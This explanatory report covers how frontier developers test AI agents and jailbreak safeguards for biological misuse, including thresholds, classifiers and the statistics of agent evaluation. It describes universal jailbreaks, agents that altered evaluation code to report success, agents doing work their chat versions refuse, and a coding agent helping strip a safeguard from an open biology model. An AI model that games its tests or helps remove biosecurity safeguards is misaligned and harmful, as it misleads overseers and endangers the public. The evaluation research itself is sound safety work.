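# Testing AI agents and jailbreak safeguards for biological misuse

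## How AI developers manage biological risk

Large language models such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series learn a lot of biology from their training data. Researchers use them to read papers, analyse data and plan experiments. A small part of this knowledge could also help someone make a biological weapon, so the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, run biosecurity programmes. Staff try to determine how much dangerous help a model could give, add safeguards and watch for misuse after release. They also have to keep the model useful for ordinary science.

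Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) divides biological risk management into four steps: threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. AI News (2026) describes each step, drawing on a longer update the company published at the same time.

Threat modelling means working out who is most likely to attempt misuse and which bottlenecks stop them today. A bottleneck may be a lack of knowledge, practical skill, equipment or money. A chatbot can provide missing knowledge far more easily than it can provide a laboratory.

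Evaluations then measure whether Gemini would help anyone get past those bottlenecks. Google DeepMind uses expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the system fail so that the company can fix its weaknesses. It also uses randomised controlled trials. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with other resources, such as the internet, and compare how well they do to measure the model's uplift, which is the improvement that comes from having it.

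Mitigations begin in post-training, the late stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Google DeepMind trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests while trying to avoid over-refusal, which is refusing legitimate ones. Separate models called classifiers flag or block risky activity while people use the system. The company also analyses usage logs for subtler patterns of misuse that these automatic checks miss.

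Monitoring results lead developers to revisit the earlier steps. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes plans from October 2024 to keep updating its classifiers with findings from monitoring, incident response and outside testers. A new kind of attack in the logs is an equally good reason to revise the threat model. Google DeepMind presents its mitigations as ongoing work and does not describe any of them as solved.

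### The July 2026 announcement

Google DeepMind published the four steps on 16 July 2026 as part of a joint "bioresilience" programme with Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company. The programme aims to prevent misuse, detect outbreaks sooner and respond to them faster. Over the previous twelve months, the two companies had formed more than 15 partnerships. According to AI News, the partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, the UK AI Security Institute, the vaccine funder CEPI and the Francis Crick Institute in London.

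Much of the programme is public health work. Working with Pacific Biosciences, Google used its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, to make DNA sequencing more accurate, which may eventually make it cheaper to look for new pathogens. Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to apply its drug-design system quickly in an outbreak. Google DeepMind also thinks that screening orders for synthetic DNA against lists of known pathogens and toxins is becoming less effective as AI design tools improve. It is exploring a biological version of SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated images and text. In the longer term it hopes for screening that predicts what a sequence does, but neither tool is close to a finished product.

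Google DeepMind said that in the six to twelve months after July it would widen its partnerships and focus on threat intelligence, evaluation methods for AI agents, and jailbreak mitigations. It is also working with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, on how to handle riskier training data, such as virology datasets.

The most visible development since then is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in model credits and computing. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, Google DeepMind's scientists will join the lab's research, and the company "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and to specialised science models. The lab will start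 with early detection, vaccines and treatments, so it does little directly for agent evaluation or jailbreak defence. There is less news on those two priorities. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a brief from September, mentions in general terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are increasing biological risk testing and tightening access controls.

### Agents, biological tools and jailbreaks

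When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the models of 2026 browse the web, write and run code, use computers and act over many steps without supervision.

An agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as code, web search or laboratory software. For example, if asked whether a river has grown warmer since 1990, a chatbot without tools answers from what it learned in training, while an agent can find the temperature records, write a program to analyse them, correct the readings from a station that reported in Fahrenheit, and draw a graph. An agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, executing its code, returning the result and prompting it for the next step. The results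 of any test of an agent therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold.

A biological tool is specialised software, often an AI model, that predicts or designs biological sequences or structures. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Such tools have mostly been used by people who already knew what to ask of them and how to read the output, but an agent could do part of that work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that may coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation and repeated refinement. The Forum expects large scientific benefits but warns that biological capabilities may become more accessible, scalable or sophisticated. According to AI News, Google DeepMind accepts that combining Gemini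 with specialised biology models, agent platforms and outside databases will make it more capable in biology. A developer that tested only the chat version would miss that gain.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, if an AI homework tutor is set up to give hints but never answers, a pupil who finds a wording that gets the answer to one exercise has found a jailbreak. If the same wording works on nearly every exercise, it is a universal jailbreak. In biosecurity, a universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in the domain. Developers worry about this more than about a single bad answer because a long technical project raises many questions, and a universal jailbreak removes the need to find a new wording for each one.

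Classifiers are among the main defences. An email spam filter is a familiar example. In an AI product, one classifier may check what the user writes while another checks the model's reply. A probe, which is a small classifier, may check the model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic designed its reply classifier to update its score as the model generates each piece of text, so it doesn't have to wait for the complete reply.

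Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrates how safeguards affect users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and that Anthropic serves an answer from another model, Opus 5, instead. Much of the blocked work must be legitimate. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version, and it considers the new safeguards just as robust. The lower count alone does not show that they are, because it could reflect fewer mistakes about harmless requests or more harmful requests getting through. Testing which explanation is right requires attacking the safeguards.

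AI News comments that a classifier tuned against known jailbreaks in a controlled evaluation may do worse against new attacks in live use. It adds that Google DeepMind does not claim otherwise.

### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A model may score poorly on a test of hard biology questions because it does not know the answers, because it refuses to give them, or because a classifier blocks its output. Developers should draw different conclusions in each case, since attackers can get past refusals and classifiers but cannot extract knowledge the model does not have.

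Developers run two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it fully attempts a task and no safeguards block it. Its value depends on elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections stop a determined user from using a capability. The protections stay on, and testers act as attackers.

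Developers use capability evaluations to determine how much protection a model needs, and safeguard evaluations to determine whether that protection is in place. A release decision requires both results. A jailbreak poses little biological risk if the model has no dangerous biological capabilities. A very capable model may be safe to release with strong safeguards and unsafe with weak ones, but its capability score will be the same in both cases.

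The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, applied this logic to model releases. Anthropic could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need stronger ones.

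Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations. The company assessed risk on Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It then released Fable to the general public with extra biological safeguards and limited direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organisations. Both configurations had the same capability, but Anthropic treated them differently because of their safeguards and users. Google similarly classes access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, separate from public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

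### The companies' thresholds

Each company sets capability thresholds in advance and commits to stricter safeguards if a model exceeds them. Anthropic calls these if-then commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop novel weapons. The scarcity of such experts is now the main barrier to these weapons.

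In footnotes to CB-2, Anthropic specifies that the weapons could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds. At CB-1, the company plans to maintain protections that include classifiers, access controls and continual testing for jailbreaks. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

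OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can enable novices to create biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the more severe level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

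Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for a threshold that calls for appropriate mitigations before launch. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that "we would not be launching" without those mitigations, and that no model had reached the level by July 2026.

All of these definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among 100,000 people with the relevant background, that is the difference between ten people and all 100,000. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is similarly vague. The same commentary treats biological misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models that a company runs on its own servers, reasoning that small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company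 can then withdraw the model. This seems too optimistic, because it assumes that the first misuse will be small, and Anthropic wrote CB-2 with pandemic-scale events in mind.

The commitments behind the thresholds also differ in firmness. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate mitigations ready in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For CB-1, it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry continuously, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

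A threshold for how much a model helps also needs a baseline for comparison. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) concluded that the company could safely release the tool because it added no material risk over other readily available structure-prediction tools. Anthropic measures CB-2 against a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparison with existing tools is a fair way to measure what one release changes. But those tools keep improving, so a developer that always compared new models with the latest alternatives could find only a small increase in risk each time, even if the total increase was large.

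## Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer has to measure what the model can do. Many of the methods date from when models only answered questions. For example, an evaluator might ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about virology, check the answers against a key and report that it got 700 right. Another team that asks the same questions should get a similar result.

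Agents make almost every step of this procedure harder. The evaluator must judge a long record of actions instead of one answer, and an agent's score depends on the software and budget the evaluator gives it. Its errors compound, although it can correct some of them, and two runs at the same task may end differently. Two more problems matter especially in biosecurity. A harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless, and an agent working with a biological tool may have a capability that neither has alone.

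### Judging a trajectory

An agent asked to check whether a river has grown warmer might take dozens of steps and then answer only "yes". A marker who sees that answer without the agent's trajectory (the full record of its steps, tool calls and outputs on one task) cannot tell whether the agent did a sound analysis or copied the answer from a newspaper. If the agent gives up, the marker cannot tell whether it failed at the statistics or the website with the temperature records was down.

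For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of agent trajectories and found that some scores were too high and others too low. Some were too high because agents looked up a benchmark's answers online or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Others were too low because a tool was missing, the scoring program had a bug, or the grader counted a refusal as a failure. On a benchmark of airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks led evaluators to understate by nearly 50% how consistently the best agents could succeed.

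In biosecurity, scores that are too low are more worrying than scores that are too high. An agent that completes 19 steps of a dangerous project and fails at the last one gets the same zero as an agent that fails at the start, even though a person might be able to complete the last step.

Biology also makes mistakes hard to see. Bad code usually crashes, but as Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) points out, an agent can choose the wrong statistical method for a biological dataset and still produce a clean graph and a confident interpretation. Phylo also investigated why agents were failing a data-analysis benchmark and found that some questions were ambiguous and some official answers were wrong. On a corrected subset, its own agent's score rose from 52% to 89%. Phylo sells that agent and so has an interest in the result, but three competing agents also gained more than 20 points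 each. Some of the gain may come from the questions Phylo dropped, so it doesn't precisely measure how far off the original benchmark was.

### Scaffold, tools and budget

The choice of scaffold can change an agent's score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. This difference of nearly ten points from the scaffold alone is more than twice the gains of two to four points that papers often present as real progress between models.

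An agent's test results depend partly on its scaffold, which is a problem for a developer with a fixed threshold. A model may fall below the threshold in the developer's scaffold, then exceed it six months after release when somebody builds a better one. The test result would then be out of date even though the model hadn't changed.

The token budget matters at least as much. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models process, and evaluators usually cap how many an agent may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this cap in its tests of hacking skills, measuring each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need for it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the most capable models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when they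 had 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the tasks that would show the greatest capability. No model finished one simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on the agent's capability.

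It is less clear how far these numbers apply to biology. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the underlying experiments, which used benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and other fields, but not biological design. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. If so, a larger budget should help an agent design proteins using software that scores each attempt, but should help much less with advice on an experiment that nobody has carried out.

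### Errors that compound and errors that get repaired

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing a 20-step project in which every step must go right. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one does not change the chances at another.

Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If this agent corrects four errors in five, its error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and its chance of completing the 20-step project rises to 0.99^20, or 82%.

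Another way to improve the odds is to run the whole project three times without repairing errors. Each try has about a 64% chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.64^3, or about 26%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%. The extra runs help little unless someone can tell which one worked.

A test made of single questions would hide most of the difference between two agents on long tasks, because scores of 95% and 99% look close. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success drops below one half. With a success rate of p per step, the answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up. This gives 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%.

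The same arithmetic supports both pessimistic and optimistic accounts of what agents can do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how small error rates turn reliable performance on short tasks into almost certain failure on long ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a task into the smallest possible steps, corrected errors as it went, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Without correction, even an agent that got each step right 99.99% of the time would almost never do that.

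In one biological test, an agent's result depended heavily on how success was calculated. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, divided a protein-design project into eight steps and ran each agent ten times on each step. The best performer on this measure, Gemini 3 Pro, got four steps right every time and the other four between 30% and 60% of the time. Multiplying its success rates for the eight steps gives about 2.7%. But it got every step right at least once, which Cai and colleagues count as success on the workflow.

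The risk depends on who is using the agent. At the same success rates, a person who could recognise a correct result at each step, and who allowed the agent ten tries at each, would get through all eight steps about 94% of the time. A person who had to accept the agent's first result at each step would succeed about 2.7% of the time. Both figures are rough because ten runs is a small sample. The test also gave agents the correct results of earlier steps where they needed them, so it did not measure whether an agent could recover from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a true end-to-end test.

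### Where independence fails

The 36%, the 82% and the 74% all depend on an assumption that real agents violate in both directions.

A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models became in later turns. Making the models larger did not help, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. The effect is therefore a bigger concern for older or cheaper models than for the best current ones.

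An agent's risk of failure can also fall as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that this risk is constant. He changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis of results from the evaluation organisation METR found declining risk for every model. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour. If the risk were constant, the agent would complete 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If the risk declined at the rate typical of these models, the agent would complete about 74% and 20%. Assuming constant risk therefore overestimates success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones, which matter more here. Ord warns that the data do not settle the exact shape of the curve, particularly at the extremes.

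A plausible explanation is that the hard part often comes early, when the agent has to understand the task and choose a workable approach. After that, it has less left to get wrong.

Repair is also doubtful, because an agent has to notice an error before it can fix it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without an outside check, and that trying can make it worse. In one comparison of three models, the most accurate repaired only 17% of its own errors, and the least accurate repaired 27%. If the agent in the example repaired one error in four instead of four in five, it would complete the 20 steps 47% of the time. However, the comparison included a model as old as GPT-3.5, and it tested reasoning without tools that could report a problem. Agents that write code get error messages, so a repair rate of four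 in five may be reasonable for programming, but it looks optimistic for the silent failures that Phylo describes.

Repeated tries have a similar weakness, because an agent that lacks a piece of knowledge will lack it on every try. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on a single try and 53% within five tries. If it had had the same 34% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% within five tries. It also solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five tries, compared with the roughly 0.5% expected from equal chances. Evidently the agent could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. So if an agent averages 36% on a set of tasks, three tries will usually bring the total to less than the 74% that equal chances would give.

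### Variation between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's benchmark score varies when the same test is repeated under the same conditions. Across 60,000 trajectories, the gap between an agent's best and worst run through the whole benchmark was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and setup. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely next token, which should in theory make repeated runs identical. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

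Evaluators judging whether a model is dangerous can tolerate a difference of a few points in its average score between runs, but scores on single tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run at a task and 0.10 on its third, so an evaluator who ran that task only once could have reported either score.

Inconsistent performance matters most for capabilities that are only just emerging. If an agent can do something dangerous one time in ten, an evaluator who runs the test ten times still has a 35% chance of seeing no success. A company would rightly reject such an agent as too unreliable to do its accounts, but someone planning misuse may be willing to keep trying if each attempt takes little time and money and a good result is recognisable.

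### Harm spread over many steps

In a simple safeguard test for a chatbot, a tester sends a harmful request and checks whether the reply contains harmful help. All the evidence is in that one exchange. With an agent, the evidence may be spread across several steps that each look harmless, just as someone planning a burglary could rent a van, ask when a neighbour will be on holiday and buy a crowbar without any one of these seeming odd.

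Much of an agent's work in biology consists of routine tasks such as downloading data, cleaning a file, installing a program and comparing results. Thousands of scientists do these every day, and whether they are harmful depends on what they accomplish together. The Frontier Model Forum argues that agents should be monitored differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be scattered across tool calls, code and access to data. Evaluators have the same difficulty. They may find nothing objectionable if they score each step separately, but to judge the whole trajectory they may have to read thousands of steps.

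*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) reports that agents sometimes carry out requests that the same model refuses when used on its own, so results from the chat version cannot safely replace tests of the agent.

### Agents combined with biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief covers capabilities that may not be apparent when an evaluator tests an agent or a biological tool alone. It describes two ways that combining them could increase risk.

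Agents could lower the barriers to using biological tools, many of which are hard to use. A user has to choose the right tool, type commands, format the input, write small programs to connect one tool to the next, and understand the output. An agent could do much of this without any new scientific insight, giving more people access to capabilities that already exist. The Forum adds that agents may be able to approximate tools with restricted access by working from published papers and open-source software.

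An agent could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping users who already have expertise to search through more designs, combine tools and optimise the results, perhaps reaching something they could not have made otherwise. The two routes, lowering barriers and raising the ceiling, correspond roughly to Anthropic's thresholds, with CB-1 concerned with people who have basic training and CB-2 with scarce expertise. They also need different tests. A developer can test for lower barriers by giving beginners an agent and seeing how far they get, but that would reveal little about what a specialist could do with it.

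The Forum calls its brief preliminary, and most of it concerns what agents may become able to do. It lists things to measure but includes few measurements. Two research groups have supplied some measurements.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested agents built on seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the tools consistently. Their failures were often due to mishandled data or trouble working unsupervised. A quiz about biological tools would have missed these problems and made the agents look more capable than they were. Several models also often refused to take part, which could have made the agents look less capable than they were.

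In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what the tools add. They gave 15 models design tasks with potential for misuse and scored the designs against existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make what the models designed. A score of zero is the average of the measured variants, and one unit is a standard deviation in the riskier direction. The models averaged 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with tools and several rounds of revision.

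The evidence is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call this a significant amplification of risk. The share of designs in the riskiest tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%. The models with tools also had more chances to revise their work, and a comparison run with extra rounds but no tools was too noisy to show how much of the gain came from revision alone. However, Wang and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort where they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

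### New channels from coding agents

Testing only whether an agent can operate existing tools may be too narrow. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2026, describes three ways agents could affect biological risk. Agents can operate biological tools for people who lack the skill, help someone modify a tool, including by removing its safeguards, and help build new tools, possibly for a narrow harmful purpose.

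Testers have reason to take seriously the risk that an agent could help someone retrain a biological model or build a new one, because both tasks are mostly programming, the skill at which agents have improved fastest. Developers of some open biological models have left dangerous data out of the training set, but this safeguard works only as long as few people can retrain the model. Building a new model does not require a large company. Righetti and colleagues point out that three graduate students built an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in four months. A developer that tests an agent only for dangerous biological knowledge would not notice that its coding skill had become relevant to biological misuse.

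Righetti and colleagues tested the second channel on a small scale. Over one weekend and for about $760, one of them used a coding agent to restore part of a capability that the developers of an open biological model had tried to leave out. She had no background in biology, and the agent never refused.

The case study is suggestive, but it covers one person working on one project, with no control group. She had worked as an AI engineer, so the study does not show what someone without technical skills could do. She could also use published code that was not available to an expert who had done similar work earlier. The model's improvement was clear on the data used for retraining, but smaller and not statistically significant on separate test data. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model poses little risk, because better ones are already public.

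The project also illustrates how errors and repairs work outside a formula. The agent found a fault in its data and fixed it. Then the machine had to restart with a larger disk, and the new session had no memory of the fix. The agent prepared the data again with the fault still in it and wasted about eight hours of training. It found the mistake only after the user had asked several questions, including whether it had remembered to remove the faulty item. An evaluator who recorded a failure after seeing only the failed run, or a success after seeing only the end, would have missed that the agent needed a person to prompt it.

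The need for data may limit what coding agents can do on the third channel. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million at 2021 prices, while the database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If harmful tools need data on that scale, faster programming will not produce them. The researchers are uncertain whether such tools need that much data, and expect the answer to vary by biological problem.

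### Barriers outside the computer

One objection to all these tests is that they take place on a computer. Someone who wanted to cause harm would still have to get materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work and avoid attracting attention. An agent that completes every digital step may therefore leave the main barrier in place.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the evidence, including laboratory trials with people, and conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. Physical work still depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed the design. *BioTIER* (2026) also notes a gap between the biological knowledge measured by benchmarks and capability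 in the laboratory, though it says AI could provide some uplift. In the protein-design test by Cai and colleagues, the evaluators installed the software in advance, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory.

An agent can often repeat a failed step on a computer in minutes. In a laboratory, another try may take days and use up materials, and it may not be clear why the last one failed. Suppose the 20-step project, with its 82% chance of success, were followed by five laboratory steps, each with a 50% chance of success and no second try. The chance of completing everything would be under 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent can score high on the digital part of a project and still be unlikely to complete the whole.

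Still, the barriers protect most against a lone beginner. An organised group may already have a laboratory and people who can use it, and lack only the design work, which agents do best. The barriers may also be lower than they seem. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis according to which the importance of tacit knowledge is overstated, and they describe experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions that a language model had written.

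An agent's success on computer tasks is poor evidence that an attack would work, but fair evidence that one obstacle has become smaller. Righetti and colleagues think the remaining obstacles therefore deserve more attention. They want governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders and to restrict access to the most dangerous new datasets, because both measures are harder to get around with a coding agent than a safeguard that relies on programming being difficult.

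## Choosing what to test

An agent may reduce one obstacle to biological misuse without reducing the others, so an evaluator has to decide which obstacle is worth testing. There are far more biology questions than anyone could ask a model, and most have little bearing on whether someone could cause harm.

### From a threat model to a task

The evaluator first names an actor, the person or group who might attempt misuse. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, expect a small extremist group to ask a model basic questions and a state weapons programme to ask about cutting-edge techniques. They argue that earlier benchmarks paid too little attention to low-skill actors, who are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. Testing for these actors is difficult because their questions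 may look the same as an innocent beginner's. In its July brief, the Frontier Model Forum also asks developers to plan for agents that carry out parts of a biological project with little human involvement.

The evaluator then lists the stages between intention and harm. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy has six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Ackerman and colleagues include non-biological work, such as keeping a plan secret, and the decision whether to try at all, since access to a capable model could make someone more confident of succeeding.

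The next step is to find the stage most likely to stop this actor today. Suppose a project has five stages, and a beginner's chances of getting through them are 90%, 80%, 10%, 70% and 90%. The beginner's chance of completing all five is about 4.5%. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this to only 5%, while a model that raised the third stage from 10% to 50% would raise it to 23%. A test for this beginner should therefore measure how much the model helps with the third stage. The same test would matter much less for a group that already gets through that stage 90% of the time.

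These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, no one who designs such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Evaluators have to reason from past cases, and a determined attacker may think of a route they missed.

Finally, the evaluator builds a harmless stand-in for the stage. The RAND study of biological tools by Lee and colleagues illustrates the whole process. Their actor has a background in the life sciences but no experience with specialised biological tools, so the obstacle is operating the software. They excluded tools that only describe or display existing biological material. From a published index of more than 1,100 tools, they chose two that its compilers had marked for immediate attention. In one task, agents had to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that biologists use as a glowing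 marker. Graders checked whether the agent found the right data and ran the tool properly, but not whether the new protein would work.

A harmless stand-in task can be easier than the riskier task it represents. All the data for the fluorescent protein were in one place, and the software came with a tutorial on that protein. When Lee and colleagues used an influenza protein instead, the data were scattered, and models were more likely to refuse. An agent's success with the fluorescent protein may therefore overstate what it could do with a riskier one. If it fails with the influenza protein, the reason may only be that it refused.

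A single task also covers only one stage. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends sets of tasks that follow successive steps of a pathway, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete all of it. The benchmark has three such tasks, which leave some steps untested.

### Which kind of test to use

The Frontier Model Forum classifies biological evaluations by method and by subject. The three methods are red-team exercises, controlled studies with people, and benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that evaluators can easily repeat and usually grade automatically.

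The four subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of biological work. The first three mostly require a model to know or explain something, while automation requires it to do the work itself. Evaluators run many of these tests, other than safeguard evaluations, after post-training but before the developer adds safeguards.

"Benchmark" can mean either a multiple-choice quiz or a task that an agent works on for hours. The table lists these separately and adds tests of particular tools and tests in a laboratory.

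| Kind of test | Cost and speed | Realism | What a poor result means | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Cheap and fast once written | Low | The model probably lacks the knowledge, if it was trying | The model knows the material, but people may not be able to use it |
| Automated agent task | Slow to build, fairly cheap to repeat | Moderate, on a computer only | A better scaffold or larger budget might still succeed | The agent can do this step on a computer |
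| Tool-use case study | Specialists must prepare each tool | High for that tool | Little about other tools | The agent can operate this tool |
| Laboratory validation | Slow, with staff and equipment | High for one physical step | The design failed, or the experiment did | The output works outside a simulation |
| Trial with people | Slowest and most expensive | Highest, though still with a stand-in | Large uplift is unlikely for similar people, if the trial was big enough | The model helps similar people with this task |

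Question sets are most useful for ruling out danger. Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find a high score hard to interpret (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). Trials with people, such as the one Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran with novices (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), come closer to measuring what developers want to know.

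Ho and Berg note that even a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may underestimate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt, or if the participants care less about succeeding than a real attacker would. Because these trials are expensive, Ho and Berg suggest running them perhaps every six months instead of for every model. Developers now release models so often that several could appear between two trials, and the evidence about those models would have to come from cheaper tests.

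Laboratory validation can also show that a model is more capable than a computer test suggested. When Liu and colleagues ran an OpenAI model's instructions on a laboratory robot, all three attempts worked, although the model had done worse in simulation. This is probably because the model did not always check its own work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person showed it each error message until the program ran.

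Evaluators usually have to combine methods in a short time. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had about a week in April 2026 to test early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to SecureBio, its staff ran question sets and agent tasks, and three experienced biologists spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the models. Unlike a test with fixed answers, these conversations allowed the model to propose its own experiments, and in one it proposed a series that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study.

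### Why question sets stopped being enough

In June 2025, question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Ho and Berg. Most of the publicly described sets were close to saturation, where models score so near the maximum that a benchmark can no longer measure improvement. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compared eight benchmarks and found signs of saturation in at least three.

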